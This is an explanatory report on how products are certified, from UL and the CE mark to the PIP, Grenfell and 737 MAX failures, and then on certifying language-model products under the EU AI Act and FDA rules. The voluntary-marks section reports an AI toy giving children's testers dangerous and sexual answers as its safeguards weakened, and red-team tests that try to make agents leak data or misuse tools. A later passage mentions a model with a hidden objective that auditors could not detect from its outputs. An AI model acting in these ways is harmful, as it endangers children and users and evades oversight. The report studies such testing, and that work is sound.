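In a study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of medical problems, and the models identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. They then gave the same problems to about 1,300 members of the public, some of whom had help from the models. People who used the models identified a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than those who relied on whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not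 follow good advice. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. But a firm that wants to know whether its triage assistant helps patients still has to test it with people who describe their own symptoms.

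## How product certification works

Certifiers use test results to decide whether a product may carry a safety mark or, in some cases, be sold. In the United States, the practice grew out of fire insurance.

### The insurers' laboratory

In 1893 Chicago held a World's Fair in buildings of plaster and jute, with miles of electric wiring beneath them. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers brought in William Merrill, an electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring, and insured the fair partly because of his inspections. Merrill then opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station, with backing from insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

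A product can meet a standard and still be dangerous in a way the standard doesn't cover. Merrill's first test report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill agreed only that it was fireproof. The work of UL and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and it proved deadly to people who inhaled its fibres.

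Makers pay for a certification mark because their customers can't inspect the product themselves. An insurer can't take apart every lamp in a building, so a maker that spends more on insulation has to compete on price with one that doesn't. A mark lets the careful maker show the difference, and one assessment can satisfy many insurers and shops. Makers also pay because American employers must use approved versions of many electrical products. The federal workplace-safety agency lists the laboratories that may approve them.

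UL charged makers the same whether a product passed or failed, and in its early decades only about half passed. It also refused to act as a consulting engineer for makers whose products failed. From 1906 its inspectors visited factories, and makers could put UL labels on individual goods that met the standard. UL issued 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

### From a standard to a mark

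Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065, a standard on how they should work. A companion guide, ISO/IEC 17067, describes certification schemes, which are sets of rules that set out which products are covered, what requirements they must meet and how they are assessed. A company that wants a safety mark for an electric kettle, for example, would have the kettle assessed under such a scheme.

The scheme specifies a standard for the kettle, with requirements such as a limit on how hot the handle may get. It should also define how much the maker can change the design before the certifier has to assess it again.

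A laboratory then tests one or more kettles, for instance by letting them boil dry. If the maker chooses the kettles, it can send unusually good ones. Under *Product-related Factory Production Control (FPC)*, a set of rules for the European mark Keymark, the certifier normally selects the samples during its first visit to the factory.

On that visit, an inspector checks whether the factory can keep making kettles like the ones tested. The inspector might look at how staff check incoming parts and what happens to kettles that fail the final test on the production line.

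As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, someone who took no part in the earlier work makes the decision. An engineer who has worked with a maker for weeks may want the project to end well, and a newcomer is more likely to notice a missing test. The American accreditor ANAB says the reviewer needs the full results, and that another certifier's certificate is not enough. According to European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021), the certifier's other customers can't help to decide either. But the reviewer and the tester may both work for the certifier, so separating them does little to counter the certifier's own interest in keeping a client.

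If the certifier approves the product, it licenses the maker to use the mark. The licence is a contract, so the certifier can enforce limits on where the mark appears and require the maker to stop using it.

The certifier then checks more kettles at intervals, which is called surveillance. If it buys five from shops and one kettle in 100 has a loose wire, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a faulty one. But if the maker has switched every kettle to a cheaper safety cut-out, the certifier can find the change by checking that part on a single kettle.

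If the kettle no longer meets the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. People will still have the kettles already sold, so the maker or a public authority may also have to organise a recall.

In a 2025 draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, ISO (2025) lists these types of scheme, which differ mainly in the checks that follow certification:

| Type | What the certifier assesses at first | Surveillance |
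|---|---|---|
| 1a | One or more samples of a product | None |
| 1b | A whole batch, by testing all or some of it | None |
| 2 | The product | Samples from the market |
| 3 | The product | Samples from the factory and checks on production |
| 4 | The product | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and checks on production |
| 5 | The product and its production or management system | Samples as in type 4, with checks on production, audits of the management system, or both |
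| 6 | A service or process | Audits of the management system and checks on the service or process |

A type 1a certificate does not cover kettles made after the test or give the maker the right to use the certifier's mark. Testing samples from shops can reveal damage in transport, but by then customers may already own other faulty kettles. Testing samples from the factory lets the certifier catch a fault before the kettles leave. In a type 5 scheme, tests alone are never enough for a certificate, even if the certifier already knows a similar product, according to European Accreditation's *Question 39.6 Evidence before certification decision* (2020). A buyer who sees only the word "certified" can't tell which type of scheme the maker used.

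### Who checks the certifier

Before an accreditation body accredits a certifier, its staff visit the certifier's offices, read a selection of files and watch inspectors at work. They accredit the certifier only for particular kinds of product and keep checking it afterwards. A certifier accredited for kettles may not be accredited for medical devices, so a buyer should check the scope on the accreditation body's public list.

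*Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), by the American accreditor PJLA, lists a separate standard for each activity: ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditors, 17065 for product certifiers, 17020 for inspectors and 17025 for testing laboratories. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, and these bodies assess one another through their association, European Accreditation. The United States has several accreditation bodies, which compete for customers.

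The accreditor examines the certifier, which examines the factory and a few kettles, and the shopper relies on both. The accreditor reads only some of the certifier's files, so it may never see the file on this kettle. Accreditation is evidence that the certifier generally works properly, but only indirect evidence that the kettle is safe.

### The EU's system and the CE mark

EU product laws set out essential requirements in general terms, for example that electrical equipment must protect people from shocks. European standards bodies write the technical details. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. This is called the "presumption of conformity". Makers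 may use other methods, but must then show that these satisfy the law.

A notified body is a certifier that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law. Each law specifies which assessment procedures, known as modules, a maker can use. The main ones are:

| Module | What the notified body does |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing: the maker checks the design and production itself |
| B + C | Examines the design and usually a specimen; the maker ensures that later products match |
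| B + D | Does the same examination, then audits the quality system for production |
| B + F | Does the same examination, then tests every product or a random sample |
| G | Examines and tests a single product |
| H | Audits the quality system for design, production and testing |

In every module, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. EU law on electrical safety allows module A for an electric kettle, so the maker can declare conformity without having an outsider examine the kettle before it goes on sale. The maker must keep technical documents that support the declaration, and national authorities can check the kettle later and order it off the market.

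A toymaker that follows harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements can use the module A procedure. If no such standards exist, or the toymaker departs from them, a notified body has to examine the toy.

A four-digit number beside the CE mark identifies a notified body that took part in checking production. A product can lack the number even if a notified body was involved, because under modules B + C that body examines only the type and does not check production. Certifiers also sell voluntary marks to makers that want more than the CE mark. In *ISO type 5 certification*, for instance, the certifier DEKRA advertises its type 5 mark as evidence that a maker has done more than the CE minimum.

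The EU AI Act uses the same structure, which the EU is now reconsidering. The European Commission (2026) expected to propose a European Product Act in the third quarter of 2026 that would combine revised rules on conformity assessment, standards and market surveillance.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, examined the design documents and audited the quality system, much as in module H. The documents specified medical-grade silicone, but from 2001 PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

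TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared false records. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. In March 2010, French health inspectors following up reports of ruptures discovered the fraud. By then PIP had sold implants for about 300,000 women worldwide. A British expert group later concluded that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

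The substitution affected so many implants that a chemical test of a few chosen at random would probably have exposed it. PIP's invoices might have exposed it too. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that the invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it, but in 2021 a French appeal court found it negligent. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

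In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits of device makers and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years for devices such as implants. During the audit, the notified body must test samples of the devices or of material from production. A dishonest maker could still cheat for years between these audits, but hiding the evidence before announced visits no longer protects it as well.

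### Cladding and insulation at Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" by companies that made and sold the tower's cladding panels and insulation.

Arconic made the panels, which had a core of flammable polyethylene. It sold them as flat sheets for riveting to a wall and as cassettes, which workers folded into shallow trays and hung on rails. In tests that began in 2004, the cassettes burned much more fiercely than the riveted sheets. The Inquiry found that Arconic concealed this from the British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels in 2008 without distinguishing between the two forms. Builders put cassettes on Grenfell Tower. Arconic denies that it misled any certifier or customer.

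Celotex made most of the insulation. In early 2014 a wall containing it failed a large fire test, in which a laboratory lights a fire at the base of a full wall and measures how far the flames spread. For the next test, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The laboratory's report did not mention the boards. Celotex then marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings, although the result applied only to the whole wall tested.

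Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, relied for years on a 2005 test of one wall to sell its product for use in other walls. It also changed the product in 2006, so the test was of a version it no longer sold. Kingspan has admitted serious failings but denies that its product caused the spread of the fire.

A certifier could have caught several of these deceptions by demanding every earlier test result, taking the test specimen apart, and comparing it with products on sale. But the Inquiry found that some of the checkers were too close to their customers. Staff at BRE, the laboratory that tested Celotex's and Kingspan's walls, had advised both companies on how to meet the test criteria, the kind of help UL had refused to give. The Board of Agrément had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously. The Inquiry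 also criticised the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which accredited the certifiers and laboratories, for relying too much on their candour.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. It set up a national regulator for construction products in 2021, and the Building Safety Act 2022 gave ministers powers to regulate many more of those products. The Inquiry wanted a single construction regulator to issue certificates itself, with all supporting test results attached. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full test history, including failures. In its 2025 response, the government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to let it test and certify products, because it would then be supervising its own work.

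### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An airliner needs a certificate from a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than most outsiders, and flying became much safer over the decades that the FAA used this method. But at Boeing, the company paid these engineers' salaries and controlled their careers. Boeing's unit of authorised employees had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

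For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development, Boeing let MCAS move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as first planned, but did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals didn't mention it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

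The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

Delegation was only part of the problem. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training the aircraft's pilots needed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training required a simulator, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. FAA engineers might have questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor if they had seen a full description of the system, but their information was incomplete and scattered among teams. An authority that delegates most checks still has to know enough about the design to recognise which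 parts to check itself.

Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and limited how often it could act. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who carry out delegated work and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond to a critical new system before it delegates the assessment of that system.

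In 2019, the FAA also took over the final check of each new 737 MAX before delivery. In September 2025, it started letting Boeing do this check again for some aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff alternating weeks.

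## Certifying products that contain AI

A product built on a language model is harder to certify than a kettle, which has one use and a design that rarely changes. The product's maker may change it every week, and a certificate for the March version is evidence about the June version only if someone has checked the differences. The model also has no single purpose. It can write bedtime stories, summarise contracts or rank patients, and an error rate that is harmless in a story could kill a patient, so a certifier can't judge whether the model is good enough until somebody specifies the use.

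EU and US law both deal with the missing purpose by regulating the finished product. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The triage assistant's provider is therefore the small firm, not the developer of the language model. Under US law, a general chatbot does not become a medical device just because some people ask it about chest pain, but software that a firm sells for triage may be one.

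### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, as it does for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and face recognition. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment before sale. In a lift, for example, a program that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but one that only shortens waiting times is not, unless its failure could endanger people.

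| System | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

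Providers that assess their own systems follow Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documents with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match those documents. No outsider has to review this assessment before the product goes on sale. National authorities can demand the documents later, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

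Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documents. It can ask for the training and test data and for more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can inspect the model and its parameters only if this is necessary and it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. A certificate lasts up to four years for uses listed in Annex III and up to five for regulated products.

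A company that sells hiring software therefore assesses itself, although its program may affect more people than a face-recognition system that a notified body must assess. It may even avoid the assessment by deciding that its system, despite having a use listed in Annex III, is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. The company must record its reasons and register the system, and it cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. New York's law on hiring software also let companies judge whether it applied to them, and few employers there published an audit.

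Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) criticise the rules for regulated products in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Whether the AI in a product is high-risk depends on whether product law already required an outside check, and legislators wrote most of those laws to address other hazards. A product with few mechanical or electrical dangers can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if its AI is dangerous. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment, but the gap follows from the text of the Act. The 2026 amendments confirm that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

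### The technical file

Whoever does the assessment works mainly from the technical file. Annex IV of the Act lists what it must contain:

- the intended purpose, the version, and how the system interacts with other software and hardware
- how the provider built the system, including any model it took from another company
- where the training data came from, and how people selected and labelled it
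- the measures of accuracy, the test results, and dated and signed test reports
- known limitations, including accuracy for particular groups of people
- the risk assessment, the arrangements for human oversight, and the security measures
- changes the provider has planned in advance, and the plan for monitoring after sale

Smaller companies may give this information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

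The triage firm can't fill in the part about the language model by itself. Under the 2026 amendments, a firm and its model supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply, and either can be fined for breaking this rule. That gives the firm a legal argument when it asks a much larger company for test results. The developer may still not want hospitals' business, and some developers may forbid high-risk uses in their terms.

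The file also has to show an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't give a figure. One firm might decide that its assistant may miss one emergency in 100, while another might accept five in 100. The assessor then has to judge whether the firm's limit is appropriate, as well as the evidence that the product meets it.

### Changes and monitoring after sale

A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The triage firm would alter the purpose if it started selling its assistant to patients at home. Rewriting the instructions to the language model would not alter the purpose but could change the assistant's accuracy, so the firm has to test the new version to find out whether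 it needs a new assessment.

The definition allows for planned changes. A provider can describe in the technical file how a system will change and how the provider will keep it compliant, and the assessor then examines this plan along with the product.

After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including an optional template. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Most such reports about medical devices go through the existing device reporting system instead. Under both systems, incidents can be reported only if someone notices them, which is hard when patients go home and don't return.

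### Dates, standards and notified bodies in late 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for uses in Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also took machinery out of the Act's assessment procedure. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

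The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management and applies to providers in any sector. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards the Commission requested were still in development that month.

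A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but it must still demonstrate that it meets the requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. This gap matters most for biometric systems. Their providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, so unless more standards are available by December 2027, every new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body.

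Notified bodies may also be scarce. Before a certifier can become one, a national authority must assess it and then notify the Commission and the other EU states. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 states had named both this authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027.

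Only a body that a state has designated and notified may do the assessments that the Act reserves for notified bodies, according to *Notification*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Certifiers' announcements can give the impression that accreditation is enough. DEKRA, for example, describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, after the Dutch accreditation council approved it for biometric systems.

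The amendments offer a temporary solution for regulated products. A notified body for medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in those devices if its existing designation included checks of its independence and its competence in AI. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, which would end it six months before the rules for products apply, but the article itself sets only the deadline for applying. BSI (2026), a British certifier, objected that the draft's checks on these bodies left out the duty to carry out their own tests when a provider's tests are inadequate.

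A provider that sells even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off improvements. It will help makers of stable products more than the triage firm, which can't easily go years without changing its design.

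Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly provided more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Jacobs and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint: they think some dangerous systems escape proper assessment. Both could be right, since a firm can face heavy paperwork for one product while a riskier one falls outside the rules.

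### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,300 medical devices with AI by December 2025, about three quarters of them for radiology. Many help doctors read scans. The FDA sometimes authorises devices that their makers haven't tested on patients. In 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that companies had recalled 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, some of them several times. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

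A maker normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A model that improves with new data could therefore need a submission for every round of training. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a plan for an AI device has three parts.

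The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans. Suppose the triage firm wants to retrain its heart-attack screen on notes from more hospitals. The firm would state what data it will add, which parts of the model will change, and what improvement it expects. "We will improve the model as technology advances" would be too vague, because nobody could plan a test for it.

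The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also sets out the criteria a new version must meet and what happens if the version fails them. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact.

The criteria need care because small declines can add up over several updates. Suppose the plan lets each version be up to one percentage point worse than the previous one at catching emergencies. An assistant that started by catching 99 per cent could pass six tests in a row and end up catching 93 per cent. The firm can prevent this by comparing every new version with the one the FDA authorised.

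Testing each update can also require a large sample. If the limit is one miss per 100 emergencies, a new version can pass at 95 per cent confidence by missing none of 300. But a version that misses only one in 200, half the limit, has just a 22 per cent chance of passing that test. The firm needs nearly 2,000 emergencies, and a rule that allows up to 12 misses, to give that version about an 80 per cent chance of passing at the same confidence. If one patient in 20 is an emergency, the firm must find about 40,000 patients for each update. A small firm might reasonably plan one update a year instead of one a month.

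A plan can only cover changes that keep the device's intended use, so selling the assistant to patients at home would need a new submission. A significant change that isn't in the plan would also need one, and a change to the plan itself usually would too. The firm can't use the plan to release a version that fails its tests. The FDA doesn't check each update before release, so it relies on the firm to follow its own protocol honestly. An inspector can later compare the test records with the plan, much as an IT auditor compares software changes with approvals.

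### The triage assistant's route to market

In the EU, the assistant is a medical device, because hospitals will use its output to make decisions about patients. Under the Medical Device Regulation, such software is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The firm should expect class IIb or III, even if it argues that nurses make the final decision, because a patient with an overlooked heart attack can die. A notified body must assess devices in all three classes.

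The assistant is also high-risk under the AI Act, both because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment and because Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Before the 2026 amendments, it was unclear which procedure such a product should follow, and the Annex III procedure would have let the firm assess its own product. The amended Act requires the assistant to follow the medical-device procedure. It does not specify which of the two starting dates applies, so the firm would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

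The firm first tests the assistant and compiles a single technical file for both laws. For a class III device, it would normally have to run a clinical investigation with patients. A notified body then audits the firm's quality management system and examines the file, including the AI requirements once they apply. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The firm then signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark with the notified body's number.

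In the United States, the firm has to find out whether the assistant counts as a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption probably doesn't cover the assistant, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its answer. The FDA also recognises in its guidance that staff may have no time for a proper review when a decision is urgent.

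If the FDA has already authorised a sufficiently similar device, the firm can submit evidence in a 510(k) submission that its own device is as safe and effective. If no such device has been authorised and the new device's risk is low or moderate, the firm can ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo process. The FDA then sets requirements that later products of the same kind must also meet. FDA reviewers mostly study the firm's documents and test results and do not test the product themselves. The language-model developer can send confidential details directly to the FDA in a master file that the triage firm never sees.

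| What someone has to examine | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's accuracy | The firm tests it and a notified body reviews the evidence | The firm tests it and the FDA reviews the evidence |
| The firm's quality management system | A notified body audits it | The FDA can inspect it |
| Planned changes | The notified body reviews them | The FDA approves a change control plan |
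| The language model on its own | Its developer tests it, and nobody certifies it | Its developer tests it, and nobody certifies it |
| Problems after sale | The firm monitors them, and national authorities can intervene | The firm monitors them, and the FDA can intervene |

The language model is likely to cause the most trouble after certification. Developers often retire old versions within a few years, while an EU certificate can last five years. When the developer withdraws the version used in the assistant, the firm has to switch to a model that may not have existed when it wrote its plan. The firm could hardly have described that change in the plan precisely enough for the FDA, and in the EU its notified body would have to approve any change that could affect safety. The firm could avoid forced changes by running, on its own computers, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can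 download. It would then have to maintain the model and decide when a better one justified another assessment.

### Voluntary marks

The owner of a voluntary mark decides what to test, so a buyer has to look up what the mark covers. Malta started one of the earliest government schemes. A 2018 law created voluntary certification for blockchain systems, and the country's Digital Innovation Authority extended it to AI the following year. The scheme used two types of systems audit, similar to the two types of SOC 2 report. Type 1 covers only the design of the system's controls and type 2 also covers how they worked over a period, but neither directly measures how often the AI is wrong.

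In 2022 Germany's association of TÜV testing companies, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British certifier) published a "certification readiness matrix". One axis lists the stages of an AI system's life, and the other lists properties such as security, robustness and explainability. For each combination, experts judge how well existing methods would let an auditor examine the system. A poor score for robustness may therefore reflect the lack of a good test rather than a fragile system. The matrix helps a certifier decide what it can honestly promise, but it does not certify products.

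Another German scheme, the AI Trust Label from the engineering association VDE, grades products from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Buyers can use the grades to compare products, as they do with energy labels on fridges, but the label itself does not indicate approval, because the scheme sets no minimum grade. The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which assesses systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias.

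Certifiers also sell early checks against the AI Act. The testing company TÜV SÜD offers a certificate that shows how close a product is to meeting the requirements. According to its announcement on PresseBox, the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the maker to use the CE mark. The certificate may help a company find gaps before a notified body does, but a buyer such as a hospital could easily mistake it for the legal assessment.

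In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. An auditor examines the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. They repeat the technical tests at least every three months, which suits a changing product better than one test before sale, though an agent can still change many times between tests. Like the fire insurers who backed William Merrill's laboratory, AIUC links certification to insurance. An insurer has a reason to want demanding tests because it has to pay claims.

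The existing marks on a toy may reveal little about its AI. The CE mark on a talking teddy bear covers hazards such as choking and fire. The EU's new toy regulation, which applies from August 2030, will also require makers to consider risks to children's mental health. In the United States, some AI toys carry a seal from kidSAFE. Its certification under the federal children's privacy law concerns how a company handles children's data, so a toy could qualify for the seal and still give a child dangerous advice.

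In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG tested several AI toys by talking to them. A bear called Kumma, which used an OpenAI model, told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, briefly stopped selling it. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on, so a certifier that asked each toy a few dozen separate questions could have missed the worst answers. A proper test would have to include conversations as long as a child might have with the toy.

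## Combining audits of organisations, models and products

The maker of a talking toy bear can add a filter or stop selling the toy, but it can't retrain a language model that belongs to another company. If testers find a fault in the bear, someone has to work out whether the cause is the toy, the model or how the developer prepared the model, and then tell the company that can fix it.

Mökander and colleagues designed their 2023 scheme for products built on language models. A governance audit examines the developer of the language model, a model audit examines the model before anyone adapts it, and an application audit examines a product that uses it. The auditors pass on their findings for one another to use as evidence or criteria.

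### What each audit covers

In a governance audit, the auditor reviews whether the developer's procedures follow good practice and can catch risks specific to language models. This review is useful because the developer's own quality staff may overlook flaws in methods they helped to choose. The auditor also makes sure there is a dated record of the model's purpose, design, training data and tests, and identifies who is responsible for what. If nobody has the job of telling customers about a new version, for example, the auditor can find that out before it causes trouble.

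A model auditor has to judge a model without knowing how people will use it. Some properties, such as gaps in the training data, don't depend on the use. For others, the auditor can test the model on many possible uses and combine the scores, but the result depends on how much weight each use gets. Suppose model A answers 95 per cent of legal questions and 75 per cent of medical ones correctly, while model B gets 85 per cent of each right. With equal weights, both score 85 per cent, but a medical triage firm should choose model B. A report for companies that build on a model therefore needs to give the score for each use.

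Mökander and colleagues suggest testing properties that relate to known harms, carry over predictably into products, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance on many tasks, robustness to unexpected input, truthfulness, and information security. They use "information security" to mean how hard it is to extract training data, such as people's names and social security numbers, from the model.

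An application audit starts with the product's purpose, which must be lawful however well the model works. The auditor also checks that the model's developer allows this use and that the product's design accounts for the model's known limitations. The auditor then measures how the product affects users, other people and the environment, whatever its purpose, both in trials before release and in use afterwards.

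| Audit | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor reports | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | Weaknesses in how the developer runs its work | The developer's managers and directors; authorities and product makers get selected parts |
| Model | The model's parameters, training data and training objectives | What the model can do and where it fails | The developer's engineers and companies that build on the model |
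| Application | The product's inputs and outputs, and public documents | Whether the product is lawful and how it affects people | The public, at least in summary |

Mökander and colleagues would require every language model developer to undergo governance and model audits but use application audits more selectively. EU law nearly reverses this emphasis, requiring a conformity assessment of the triage assistant but no certificate for the language model inside it.

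They base the scheme on seven claims. They argue that language models need external auditors, checks that go beyond compliance, and audits of both the organisation and the technology. Developers know little about how others will use their models, so someone also has to document each model's limitations for the companies that build on it. Some auditing has to continue after release, because nobody can foresee every effect of a product. Their claim that auditors and developers must actively collaborate is harder to accept, because an auditor who helps to design a safeguard may later have to judge it.

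### How much the auditor has to see

The scheme borrows its levels of access from a 2022 article by Adriano Koshiyama, Emre Kazim and Philip Treleaven. At the lower levels, auditors work from public information or compare a system's inputs with its outputs. At the middle levels, they can change the model's parameters and review what its developer trained it to do. At the highest level, called "white-box" auditing, they can see everything the developer can, including its internal procedures and its reasons for building the model as it did. Many AI researchers use "white-box" more narrowly, to mean access to a model's parameters, so a company that offers an auditor white-box access may be offering only the parameters.

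Governance audits need the most access because an auditor can't tell from a model's answers who approved its release or which warnings managers ignored. The auditor has to read internal documents and question staff, usually under a confidentiality agreement. This access also lets the auditor examine the safeguards around risky projects that the developer may not want to discuss in public. An application auditor measuring how often the triage assistant understates urgency needs its inputs, its outputs and the right answers, but not the model's parameters.

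This ranking considers only access to the developer and its model. The right answers for the triage assistant depend on what later happened to the patients, and hospitals may guard those records as closely as a developer guards its model. Application auditors may also miss faults that a customer can't see, as did the team in the hidden-objective experiment that could only exchange messages with the model. They have to rely on the model auditor having checked for such faults.

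### How results pass from one audit to another

Suppose a model auditor finds that the language model underrates the severity of symptoms when people describe them in Portuguese. The developer adds this to the model card, a short public document about the model's uses and limitations. The application auditor can then require the triage assistant either to turn away descriptions in Portuguese or to pass a separate test on them. Without the model audit, the application auditor might have tested only English.

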